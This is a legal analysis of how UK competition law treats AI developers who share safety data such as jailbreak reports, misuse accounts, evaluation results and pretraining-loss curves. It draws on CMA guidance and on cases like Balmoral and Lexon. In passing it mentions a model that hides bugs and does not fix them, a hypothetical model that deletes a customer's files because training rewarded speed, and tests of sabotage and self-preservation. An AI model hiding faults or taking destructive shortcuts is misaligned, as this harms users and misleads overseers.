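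If several developers combine their safety techniques and license them as a package, the Technology Transfer Order does not cover the resulting technology pool. Licences from the pool generally fall outside the Order because the contributors set the terms together, so more than two undertakings are involved. The agreement that creates the pool is also outside the Order, even with only two contributors, because it does not itself allow a licensee to produce anything. When the government consulted on *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, some respondents asked it to specify when patent pools could benefit, but it made no substantive change.

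If three developers license their classifiers to a joint venture that uses them to run an evaluation service, the Specialisation Order can cover those licences. If the venture also licenses the combined classifiers to outsiders, the CMA treats that licensing as a technology pool.

Separately, under the draft guidance, a pool will generally fall outside Chapter I, whatever its members' market shares, if it meets eight conditions. Any interested owner of relevant technology must be able to take part in creating the pool, and the pool must license its package to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Its members must limit exchanges of sensitive information to what the pool needs, and must remain free to develop competing products. The pool must also include only essential technologies, disclose which rights it includes, let anyone challenge those rights and accept only non-exclusive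 licences from its members.

The condition that every technology be essential is a serious obstacle to pooling safety techniques. A technology is essential if nobody can make the product, or comply with the relevant standard, without it. Three ways of detecting the same kind of misuse are substitutes, and the CMA expects a pool of substitutes to restrict competition because the owners would jointly set the price of rival technologies. A classifier for dangerous requests and a monitor for deceptive behaviour complement each other, but each is essential only if it has no viable substitute or a standard requires it.

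A developer that wants many rivals to use its technique can avoid these problems by licensing it to each of them separately. Each licence is then an agreement between two undertakings, and the Order can exempt it if it meets the Order's conditions.

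## Which evaluation and incident data are competitively sensitive

The 2022 Orders do not cover stand-alone exchanges of information, so developers who only warn each other about misuse or compare test results cannot rely on them. These developers have to assess each exchange individually under Part 8 of the Horizontal Guidance, which covers information of every kind, from raw computer logs to remarks at a meeting. If an exchange is part of a larger project, the CMA assesses the exchange and the project together.

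Developers first need to know whether any of the information they exchange is competitively sensitive. Whether the exchange is lawful also depends partly on how they pass the information on.

### The test for sensitivity

Information is competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty about competition in a market or can influence the strategy of other companies. The CMA typically considers how useful the information would be to rivals in setting their strategy. A company must often protect such information to keep or improve its competitive position. Prices very often qualify, but information with no direct effect on prices can qualify too.

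Suppose a developer warns a rival that criminals are opening accounts with stolen credit cards. The rival can check its own payments without learning anything about the developer's products or plans. If the developer adds that it will postpone its next model by two months to fix the problem, the rival may decide it can postpone its own. One incident report could contain both statements, so developers need to check each part separately.

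A developer's secrecy about information is useful evidence that the information is competitively sensitive. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material was confidential and might help other developers move faster. Information with that effect could well influence a rival's strategy. Secrecy is not conclusive, though, because a company may also hide a finding that is dangerous or embarrassing.

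### Public information

Exchanging genuinely public information is unlikely to break the law. Information is genuinely public if all competitors and customers can readily obtain it, at no greater cost than the companies exchanging it. The price on a petrol station's roadside board is an example. But if station owners across the country sent each other all their prices in real time, that data would not be genuinely public unless they also published it, because an outsider would have to drive around constantly to collect it.

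Test results on a released model may or may not be genuinely public. Anyone can put 500 published questions to a public chatbot and count the correct answers. But few outsiders could afford to run thousands of long tasks, and none could repeat a test that the developer ran with the model's safeguards switched off. Results from these two kinds of test become genuinely public only when someone publishes them.

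Competitors can also reduce uncertainty by adding something private to public information, such as more detail, more frequent figures or a comment on what the figures mean. Suppose a developer has published that its model refuses 92% of dangerous requests. It can repeat that figure to a rival without revealing anything new, but telling the rival privately that 92% will be good enough for the next launch reveals part of its plans.

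### Individual, aggregated and raw data

Data are more sensitive if they are detailed and a rival can tell which company they describe. Combining several companies' data usually makes them less sensitive, but the effect is weaker when few companies take part. Suppose three developers learn that together they closed 900 accounts for attempted cyberattacks last month. A developer that closed 300 knows that the other two together closed 600. If only two developers took part, each could work out the other's exact figure by subtracting its own.

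The CMA considers an exchange of aggregated data unlikely to restrict competition unless it involves relatively few companies with a large enough share of the market. The leading AI developers may fit that description. The CMA also warns that in a very tight and stable oligopoly, companies can tell from aggregated data that someone has departed from a collusive arrangement, even if they can't tell who. If developers had secretly agreed to slow down, for example, a monthly total of the computing power they used for training could reveal a breach.

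Raw data may be less sensitive than processed data. In its response to the consultation on the draft Guidance, Clifford Chance objected that this gives false comfort if everyone processes the data in the same way, and the final Guidance has a footnote to similar effect. The raw data from an AI evaluation are often transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and a rival can easily calculate the score from them if the scoring method is standard. The transcripts may even be more sensitive than the score, because the rival could study how the model solved each task or train its own model on them.

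Developers cannot rely on being vague either. According to the CMA, even an imprecise or inaccurate statement can influence a rival, especially if it comes directly from a competitor. But precision can affect how serious the exchange is. Clifford Chance cites a 2019 judgment in which the EU General Court found that a conversation about a trader's confidential positions was not a restriction by object, because the information was neither precise nor detailed.

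### How quickly AI data become historic

Older data are generally less sensitive, and statements about the future are more sensitive. Historic data are unlikely to reveal what a competitor intends to do. The CMA sets no fixed age at which data become historic, but it considers them safely historic if they are several times older than the industry's average pricing cycle, or than its average contract length where that indicates how often prices change.

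The cycle can be very short in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists five OpenAI releases in seven months: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro in October, GPT-5.2 Pro in December, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March. They came about seven and a half weeks apart on average. If the release cycle were the right measure, and "several times" meant three or four, test results would become historic after five to seven months.

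This calculation is only a rough guide, because releases are not price negotiations. If business customers typically sign contracts for a year, the same reasoning gives three or four years. The CMA also considers the age of the information companies normally use for business decisions. If developers use the last year's test results to plan new models, those results are not yet historic.

In some past cases, the European Commission treated data on individual companies as historic once they were more than a year old. But the EU General Court found in a 2019 case about Sony that the results of past auctions were highly relevant to competition for future contracts.

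The age of a model can also be a misleading guide to whether its safety data is historic. A score for a model that nobody uses any more may be historic while the method used to train that model is still in use. Similarly, a 2025 jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) is current information about a developer's current models if it still works on them.

### Exchanges that restrict competition by object

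The CMA lists eight types of exchange between competitors that authorities or courts have found to be restrictions by object in individual cases. The second column gives possible equivalents in the AI industry, not decided cases.

| Information exchanged | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Current prices and future pricing intentions | What a developer will charge for its next model |
| Current and future production capacity | How much computing power a developer has and will add |
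| Current or future commercial strategy | Which abilities a developer will train its next model to have |
| Arrangements relating to current and future demand | How a developer will ration access if too many customers want a new model |
| Forecasts of future sales | How many subscribers a developer expects next year |
| Current financial state on a particular market, and business strategy | That a coding assistant is losing money and its developer may withdraw it |
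| Public prices, where the context gives reassurance about future conduct | A published price list, with a private remark that no cuts are coming |
| Parts of a potential entrant's launch plans | When a start-up will release its first model |

Computing power is like a factory's capacity because it limits how many customers a developer can serve and how large a model it can train. The CMA considers current information on spare capacity particularly likely to reduce uncertainty. If a developer says that a third of its chips will be free from March, a rival may infer that a large training run will start then. The table's last row concerns a company yet to enter the market, but an established developer's release date could be just as revealing because it is part of the developer's commercial strategy.

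Clifford Chance called an earlier version of the list misleading. It argued that all the cases involved information about a company's future intentions, so they did not show that exchanging current data alone restricts competition by object. The CMA kept the list but narrowed two entries, in line with the firm's suggestions, so that they refer to sales forecasts and to a company's financial state on a particular market.

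The disagreement matters for data such as the computing power a developer used last week. In one of the CMA's examples, luxury hotels in a city exchange their current occupancy rates and revenues, which lets them work out one another's current prices. The CMA thinks this exchange is likely to be a restriction by object. Clifford Chance pointed out that for over a decade the European Commission had used similar facts as an example of an exchange that was not a restriction by object. Even on Clifford Chance's view, figures for spare capacity can be a problem because they can indicate what a company will do next.

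### Sorting AI safety data

The CMA has not classified AI safety data. The table applies its factors to eleven types of data that developers might want to share.

| Data | Usual sensitivity | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts used by malicious actors | Low | They identify a wrongdoer, not a developer's plans | The list includes legitimate customers |
| Jailbreak methods | Low | They mainly help others to defend their models | The report explains a secret safeguard or describes an unreleased model |
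| Software vulnerabilities | Low | Many companies may use the same faulty software | The fault reveals the design of a developer's own systems |
| Evaluation methods | Low to medium | They show how to measure a risk | A secret method is also useful for improving products |
| Results on released models | Low | Customers and rivals can often run similar tests | The test needs special access or is very expensive |
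| Results on unreleased models | High | They show how good the next product is and whether it is nearly ready | The developer publishes them |
| Incident causes | Medium | The cause may reveal training methods or planned changes | The report gives only the general lesson |
| Customer identities | High | Rivals could target each other's customers or agree to leave them alone | The customer has already announced the relationship |
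| Training compute | High | It indicates the size of the next model and when it could be ready | The figure concerns an old model |
| Safety spending | Medium to high | It shows how much a rival invests in one aspect of quality | The figure is old or combines many companies |
| Release dates | High | They reveal launch plans | The developer has announced the date to customers |

Evaluation methods are hard to classify as competitively sensitive or not, because a test can also be used in training. Suppose a developer has an automatic check for whether a model has fixed a bug or only hidden it. Its safety team uses the check to measure deception, but the developer could also use it in training to reward real fixes, which would make a better coding assistant. Describing the check privately to one rival could therefore help that rival compete with everyone else.

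Incident causes are easier to separate from commercial information. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files because training rewarded it for finishing quickly. Other developers need to know that rewarding speed made the model skip a confirmation step, but not who the customer was, how the developer calculated the reward or when the corrected model will come out.

The share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety can be competitively sensitive, because a developer that devotes 8% might cut this to 5% on learning that its main rival devotes 5%. In one of the CMA's examples, three companies with 80% of a stable market tell one another a large part of their variable costs, saying they want to become more efficient. The CMA does not regard this as a restriction by object, because the companies cannot deduce one another's prices, but thinks it is likely to have restrictive effects.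 A third party could compile an anonymous ranking instead, although in such a concentrated market even aggregated data might help the companies collude.

A developer can instead publish its own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on the pace of AI development. A statement about how a company would respond to its rivals can be more sensitive than the figures published with it, though this one is too general to reveal much about Anthropic's plans.

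### Misuse data and the counterfeit-seller example

The CMA's closest example for misuse data involves counterfeit goods. A brand owner finds social media accounts selling counterfeits under names similar to her brand's. Her lawyers ask one platform to remove an account and block its user, and they supply identifying details such as the seller's email and IP addresses. She then asks the platforms to share these details with others so that the seller cannot move to another platform.

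The CMA does not consider platforms sharing details of counterfeiters a restriction by object, since the purpose is to stop counterfeit sales. It also thinks the details are unlikely to be competitively sensitive. If the platforms needed to exchange sensitive information, they would have to limit it to what is objectively necessary to identify the counterfeiter. They should also document the exchanges.

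An AI developer might similarly discover that someone is using its model to write ransomware, close the account and send the user's details to rival developers. This is very close to the CMA's example. The details help the others to recognise a criminal, and they reveal nothing about the developer's prices or next model. (Data protection law would still apply to any personal data.)

However, selling counterfeits is illegal, while developers also close accounts for conduct that only breaks their terms of service. Suppose three developers share a list of closed accounts that includes a start-up that trained a competing model on their models' answers. If all three refuse to serve the start-up, the list may have helped them shut out a competitor. Their legal risk would be lower if they listed only accounts linked to crime or serious danger and left out customers whose conduct harmed only the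 developers' business.

A suspicious account may also belong to an innocent customer. If criminals have stolen a hospital's password and a warning names the hospital, rivals learn who supplies its AI. The warning might need only the criminals' IP addresses and a description of their methods. Another of the CMA's examples gives some support for sharing information about ordinary customers. In it, financial companies keep a shared database that helps them assess the risk of serving new customers. The CMA does not regard the database as a restriction by object, though it could have restrictive effects. The example supports sharing information relevant to the risk a customer poses, but not a general list of customers.

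A counterfeiter's email address also reveals nothing about how a social media platform works, but a misuse report may include the criminal's requests, the model's answers and an explanation of why a safeguard failed. The explanation is the most useful part for other developers who want to improve their safeguards, and also the most likely to reveal a secret method.

The CMA does not expect the exchange between platforms to disadvantage businesses unaffected by counterfeiting. The comparison is weaker for AI developers, because criminals can move to almost any developer with a capable model. A small developer that does not receive the warnings may end up serving the people its larger rivals have expelled, and business customers may come to see it as less secure.

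### The 2025 cross-evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, an exercise that shows how developers can share results without sharing their most sensitive data. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests.

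Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported on 28 August that Anthropic and OpenAI had published their findings simultaneously. The tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

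The results were probably not very sensitive, because customers were already using all six models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5, which was not tested, on 7 August, three weeks before Techzine's report. However, because safeguards were relaxed, an ordinary customer could not have repeated every test, so until publication each company may have known things about the other's models that the rest of the industry did not. Publishing the findings removed most of that advantage.

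If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 in July, it might have learned how capable the model was and that its launch was near. Developers can have outsiders test unreleased models without informing a rival. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the US and UK AI safety institutes had early access to o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. The institutes did not sell competing models, so OpenAI could show them o1 without revealing its plans to another developer.

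### The published pretraining-loss figures

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published more sensitive data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln(4), or about 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

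Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. He acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased model.

Outsiders quickly drew conclusions that could help a rival decide whether to pay for a larger pretraining run. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss had changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concluded that nearly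 all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence that pretraining was still improving.

Most of the models on the chart were already public, and some were years old. Their individual figures might count as historic, but together they show a trend that can help a rival predict how strong OpenAI's next models will be. The figure for the unreleased model is even more sensitive.

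Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and published Anthropic's loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's general measure of ability.

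Anthropic may have withheld the same figures a month earlier. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that they were in the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted, though he had no inside information.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. This is less sensitive than the size of the next training run because it is only an upper limit and describes completed runs. It could still influence a rival that had assumed it needed far more computing power to catch up.

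If OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged these curves privately, they would have shared competitively sensitive information. Kaplan explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so the figure for an unreleased model provides information about a future product. Publication gave every developer and customer the same figures, so repeating them now adds little new information. Publication does not rule out a concerted practice, however, because competitors can also coordinate through public statements.

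The two companies' loss figures are hard to compare, so they reveal less than they appear to. OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own code, and results also depend on how a model divides text into pieces. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. If developers agreed on a common test, both regulators and rivals could compare companies more easily, which would make the figures more useful for safety but also more competitively sensitive.

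Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Rivals would learn from such a promise the conditions under which a developer will hold back its next model, whereas the curves mostly describe models that developers have already trained.

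## When an exchange of safety data becomes unlawful

Competitors may talk to each other, and sharing even sensitive information is not in itself unlawful. Chapter I covers an exchange only if it involves some form of coordination between the companies. Safety researchers who share information have seldom made an agreement, so the main risk for them is a concerted practice, which does not require one. In British cases, a single meeting has been enough to establish a concerted practice, and so have messages that were partly false.

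### From a conversation to a concerted practice

Each developer must decide its own conduct independently, though it may watch its rivals and react to what they do, for example by cutting its prices after a rival does. According to the CMA, this requirement rules out any contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals the developer's own plans to a competitor, if the object or effect is to replace normal conditions of competition.

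In a concerted practice, the companies' coordination must lead to conduct on the market. That link would often be hard to prove, so the law presumes that companies that take part in the contact and stay active on the market use what they learned, unless they can prove otherwise.

Suppose a researcher tells a friend at a rival developer that her company will cut a month of safety tests before its next launch. Two weeks later, the rival shortens its own tests. The rival may have planned to do so all along, but it would have to prove that.

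An exchange can be unlawful even if the recipient reveals nothing in return, but the recipient must know what was disclosed. Sending an email does not prove that anyone read it, and a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its employee never opened the message. Replying, or being in the room when the disclosure was made, usually proves that the recipient knew the information.

A company that hears something it should not have heard can avoid the presumption by publicly distancing itself or by reporting the contact to the authorities. Distancing is public if the company does it openly towards the other participants. The CMA advises a company to say at once that it cannot discuss the subject and to ask for a change of topic. If the others carry on, its representative should leave in a way that makes the reason obvious, and make sure the minutes or the company's own notes record it.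 Distancing depends on how the others understood the company's intentions, so an engineer who says nothing and privately resolves to ignore a rival's launch date has not distanced the company.

### Balmoral and the single meeting

The Court of Appeal's *Balmoral Tanks Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2019) concerned steel tanks that store water for sprinkler systems. Four manufacturers had run a cartel since 2005. Balmoral entered the market in late 2011, and the others tried to recruit it. In July 2012 its managing director met two of his counterparts at a hotel in Tamworth, where he refused to join the cartel and said Balmoral would compete.

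He then stayed for more than an hour and talked about prices. When he was asked what he would quote for a common size of tank, he said between £15,000 and £17,000. The CMA had secretly recorded the meeting. Later that day, one of the other companies revised a bid to £15,850 a tank. Two days later, Balmoral offered £14,900 and eventually won the job.

Balmoral had refused to join the cartel and had undercut one of its members. The CMA still found that the exchange of prices restricted competition by object and imposed a penalty of £130,000, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal upheld. The courts reasoned that the tanks were similar enough for price information to be useful, and that one indication of future prices could affect many bids. Balmoral argued that nobody could tell whether uncertainty had fallen without comparing what each company knew before and after the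 meeting. The court rejected this, noting that Balmoral did not claim to have revealed its prices at earlier meetings.

The judgment does not make every meeting about prices unlawful. But it quotes the EU Court of Justice's explanation that, while a complex cartel may need regular meetings over a long period, a single meeting may be enough to coordinate a one-off change in one aspect of competition. The date of a model launch fits the second case well, because two developers could agree on it in a few minutes at a safety conference without further contact.

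The CMA's *It only takes one meeting to break competition law* (2019) presented the ruling as a strong message to company directors. AI developers should probably give the same warning to research staff, who are more likely than directors to meet their counterparts at other companies.

### Lexon and the value of reassurance

*Lexon (UK) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021), a Competition Appeal Tribunal case, concerned nortriptyline, an antidepressant on which the National Health Service spent £38 million in 2015. For five years the UK had only two authorised suppliers, apart from imports, and prices rose steeply before new suppliers began to push them down. Between July 2015 and May 2016 Lexon, a wholesaler with an interest in one of the new sources of supply, exchanged information with King, an established supplier, and later with Alissa, which was about to enter the market.

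Much of what the companies told each other was vague. Lexon's director falsely assured King that low prices attributed to another supplier, Teva, were "fictitious", because Teva would have been selling at a loss given the minimum price Lexon charged it. Alissa wrote that it wanted only a modest 20% share. At a meeting in a London hotel, Lexon's director said it was "business as usual" and his strategy had not changed.

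Lexon argued that it had given no specific prices, that some of the information was public or about Teva, and that prices were falling fast anyway. The Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed the appeal. It held that the exchanges had the object of reducing uncertainty about prices, customers and likely competitors. False information could still make King compete less hard, and Alissa's intentions mattered even though it had not yet sold any tablets. Even public information had some value, because competitors could use it to check what they already believed.

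The CMA fined Lexon £1,220,383. King and Alissa, which admitted the infringement, paid reduced fines of £75,573 and £174,912, according to Pharmacy Business' *Lexon disappointed with ruling after appeal tribunal upholds CMA fine of £1.2m*. The CMA also applied to disqualify Lexon's director from running companies. The Tribunal found that his company's infringement met the first legal condition for disqualification.

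For AI developers, the most useful lesson is that reassuring rivals can weaken competition. Suppose a developer reports a serious failure to its rivals and adds that its release plans are unchanged. Even without a date or any technical detail, a rival that was about to bring its own launch forward may decide that it need not hurry. The context matters, since a safety report would have a legitimate purpose and the exchanges in *Lexon* had none. But that purpose does not explain why the developer mentioned its release plans.

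### Bond traders and housebuilders

In February 2025 the CMA concluded five cases about UK government bonds. Between 2009 and 2013, traders at rival banks had used private one-to-one chatrooms to share information relevant to pricing. Each case involved two banks, which exchanged information on between 3 and 41 dates. One trader was involved at each of four banks, and two were involved at Royal Bank of Canada.

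Four banks agreed to pay a total of £104.46 million: £34.2 million for Royal Bank of Canada, £29.7 million for Morgan Stanley, £23.4 million for HSBC and £17.16 million for Citi. Deutsche Bank paid nothing because it had reported its conduct. The CMA found restrictions by object and made no finding on effects. It said the fines would have been substantially higher if the banks had not since taken unusually extensive steps to prevent a repeat.

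These cases are only partly comparable to AI safety work, because the traders discussed prices and a researcher in a group chat about jailbreaks usually does not. But they show that one employee's private chat can make a whole company liable, and that the company can be fined more than a decade later.

The CMA suspected seven of Britain's largest housebuilders of sharing sensitive information between January 2022 and February 2024. The suspected exchanges covered sale prices, numbers of viewings and incentives for buyers, according to the trade magazine *Housebuilder*. In October 2025 the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments in relation to suspected anti-competitive conduct* (2025) closed the investigation without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The companies will pay £100 million towards affordable housing, stop sharing certain types of information, improve their training and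 support new guidance for the industry. The CMA (2025) says the payment is the largest that companies under investigation have made through commitments.

The CMA made no infringement decision, so the case is weak evidence of where the legal line lies, but it does show what the CMA may ask for. The CMA's *Investigation into suspected anti-competitive conduct by housebuilders* notes that even the ban on sharing sale prices allows limited exceptions. AI developers could likewise agree, before any investigation starts, on guidance that separates useful warnings from commercial information.

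### When the exchange itself is a restriction by object

An exchange of sensitive information restricts competition by object if it can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the participants will change their conduct on the market. According to the CMA, the nature of the contact matters more than how often it happens.

One example in the Horizontal Guidance is close to AI safety. Competitors worried about stricter regulation meet to prepare a common position and exchange information about the regulated features of their existing products. This does not restrict competition if the information is historic and reveals nothing about their market strategies. If they then discuss future products, or how they would react to one another, they may reach an understanding that nobody will sell a product better than the law requires, which the CMA would treat as a restriction by object.

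Five developers preparing a response to a proposed AI law could therefore compare old test results, but they should not tell one another which safeguards their next models will have. If each learned that the others planned to do only the legal minimum, it could do the same without fear of losing customers to them.

As with other agreements, an exchange may fall outside the object category if it has proven and significant benefits specific to it. The CMA would then have to examine its effects.

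In the benchmarking example, three companies with 80% of a market compare costs. The exchange is assessed by its effects on competition because none of the three can deduce the others' prices. The CMA would probably assess three leading developers the same way if they told each other every month what their safeguards cost per million requests.

### Concentrated markets and closed databases

An exchange among a few large companies is riskier than the same exchange among many small ones. A small group can more easily reach an understanding, notice when a member departs from it and respond. Large companies also face less competition from outside the group. The CMA sets no market share threshold for harmful effects, but it expects problems in tight oligopolies and few in very fragmented markets.

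There are few leading AI developers, and the cost of computing power makes entry difficult. But the CMA regards rapid growth, frequent entry and disruptive innovation as signs that a market may be too unstable for coordination. A developer whose rival may overtake it in two months has less reason to trust a tacit understanding. This argument applies better to prices, which change constantly, than to a single decision about whether to delay a launch.

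A safety database may also harm competition if outsiders cannot get access to it, the data are strategically important and the members cover a large part of the market. Delayed access can be enough, for example if a smaller developer learns of a new jailbreak six weeks after its rivals.

The harm may also occur in a related market. If the members sell tools that detect attacks, exclusive access to incident reports would help them see where new products are needed, while independent security companies could not. Fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory access rules reduce both risks.

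The CMA's example of a medical shortage shows how it would deal with both kinds of harm. Producers of essential medical products face frequent shortages, and their trade association wants to collect data on demand, stocks and production capacity so that its members can adjust supply. If the producers exchanged this information directly, each would learn what the others were going to do. Producers outside the association could also be at a competitive disadvantage.

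The CMA suggests that a consultancy collect the data under non-disclosure agreements and return only aggregated, non-sensitive figures. If the producers needed to share more, for instance to decide where best to switch production, they could share only what was indispensable. They would also have to document the exchanges, avoid discussing prices, open the project to every manufacturer of the product, including those outside the association, and end it when the shortage was no longer urgent.

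AI developers might want a similar arrangement during a large cyberattack, to find out who has engineers or computers to spare. Figures on spare computing power are commercially sensitive, so a consultant could collect them and match offers with needs without giving anyone else the full list.

### Senders, recipients and intermediaries

An intermediary can make an exchange safer by filtering the information, but it can also pass on information that the competitors could not lawfully have shared directly. The CMA assesses each participant's liability separately.

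| Participant | When it may be liable | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | It intends the intermediary to pass the information on, or expressly or tacitly agrees to this. It may also be liable if it could reasonably foresee that the intermediary would do so for an anti-competitive purpose, and accepted the risk | A developer gives an evaluator its launch date, knowing that the evaluator will tell a rival |
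| Recipient | It knows of the anti-competitive aims and intends to contribute to them | A rival asks the evaluator for the date so that both can launch later |
| Intermediary | It intends to contribute to the competitors' common aims, and knows of their conduct or could foresee it and accepted the risk | The evaluator carries messages until both have settled on a date |

A developer is not liable if an evaluator unexpectedly discloses its confidential information to another company. Once the recipient has read the information, it faces a greater risk of liability, because it is presumed to use what it knows even when the exchange is indirect. It should object or report the contact.

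In February 2026 the CMA began investigating CoStar, an intermediary whose tool STR lets competing hotels compare their performance, and the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott. STR has collected and anonymised hotel data for more than 25 years, according to the law firm WFW's *UK CMA investigation into collusion by hotel chains* (2026). Hotel Management Network's *UK launches competition probe into Hilton, IHG and Marriott* describes the data as aggregated and reports that the CMA had reached no conclusions at that stage. The CMA set aside the period to August 2026 for initial information gathering, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026).

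Opening a case does not show that the hotels or CoStar broke the law. But developers need to check what a participant can work out from the data it gets back, because using an independent company and calling the data "anonymised" may not be enough to protect a database from legal challenge.

### The Frontier Model Forum and government testers

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in advanced AI. Because members send this information for others to receive, none could claim that it did not expect the Forum to pass it on. Whether the arrangement is lawful therefore depends on what members share and how they use it.

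Most reports of vulnerabilities and threats should be easy to defend, since they help members protect themselves and usually reveal little about commercial plans. Reports of capabilities of concern are harder to defend. A warning that current models can help with a particular kind of cyberattack is useful to everyone, but a warning that a member's unreleased model can do so also reveals to rivals how strong that member's next product is. The Forum could lower the risk by removing the developer's name and describing the capability in general terms, although with so few members, rivals may still guess whose model it is.

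The Forum's members include several of the largest developers, so a warning shared only among them could disadvantage other developers. Offering the same warnings to any developer that can keep them secure would address much of this concern.

A government institute that tests several companies' models knows more about those models than any one of the companies does, and may have seen three unreleased models in the same month. Chapter I does not apply to the institute if it is not an undertaking when it does this work, which is probably true of the UK AI Security Institute, but it still applies to developers who use the institute to communicate with each other.

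Giving the institute a model to test is not an indirect exchange with competitors, because the developer has a legitimate reason and expects confidentiality. The institute can also tell all developers about a new type of attack it finds. The risk begins when it tells one developer how another's unreleased model performed, or passes proposals about launch dates between them. A separate test team for each company would help, as would a rule that teams share only general lessons. If the institute publishes combined results, it should check that the companies cannot identify one another's models from the scores.

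### Public statements and conditional safety policies

Companies can engage in a concerted practice even through public statements. The CMA gives the example of a chief executive who says on an earnings call that her industry needs higher prices and that she would follow any increase her competitors announced. This can be an invitation to collude, and if competitors then make similar statements or act on hers, the result may be a restriction by object. In another example, four suppliers with 70% of a market keep announcing and revising prices months before customers can order at those prices, and their executives comment on how the other suppliers should change their prices. The CMA thinks this is likely to be a restriction by object, because customers gain little from prices that will probably change.

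The Guidance therefore warns companies against publicly announcing strategic steps that depend on what competitors do. Some AI safety policies come close to this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include acknowledging the change publicly and keeping OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

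Such clauses arguably signal a strategy. Safeguards cost money and sometimes make a model refuse harmless requests, so a developer that keeps them may lose customers to one that does not. A promise to keep them only if rivals do the same is similar in structure to the chief executive's promise to follow a price rise. The CMA would treat a company's statement as a restriction by object if it revealed to competitors how the company would react to their conduct and did not clearly benefit customers.

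The stronger arguments are that the clauses are lawful as OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote them. A company that publishes its own policy has not coordinated with anyone unless others take up the signal. The clauses use the word "may" and do not include a rival's name, a date or a price. Publishing them also has a legitimate purpose, because customers, governments and the public can learn when protection could change. The legal risk would rise if several developers issued matching clauses in quick succession, or if one announced that it would delay its next model by three months provided that a named rival did too. A developer can reduce its legal risk by tying policy changes to the level of safety risk and treating a rival's release only as evidence about that safety risk.

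Joint statements need more care, because competitors have to talk to each other to write one. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They wrote that they had restricted who could see the weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause in their research. Such a statement should cause little difficulty if each company describes a security risk and the precautions it has already decided to take. It would be much riskier if the companies used it to agree on limits to their future research, since Chapter I expressly covers agreements that control technical development. The conversations behind the text matter too, because staff can draft a paragraph about a dangerous finding without knowing when the other company's next model will come out.

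### Information that the law requires developers to share

The Chapter I prohibition does not apply to an exchange that the law requires, but encouragement from a public authority, such as a minister urging developers to share incident reports, does not exempt an exchange.

A legal duty to exchange information protects companies only for the exchanges it requires. The CMA describes rules that require companies to exchange information to reduce animal testing. If the companies can choose how to comply, Chapter I applies to those choices. They might exchange ranges instead of exact figures, have a trustee combine the data, and share no more often than necessary.

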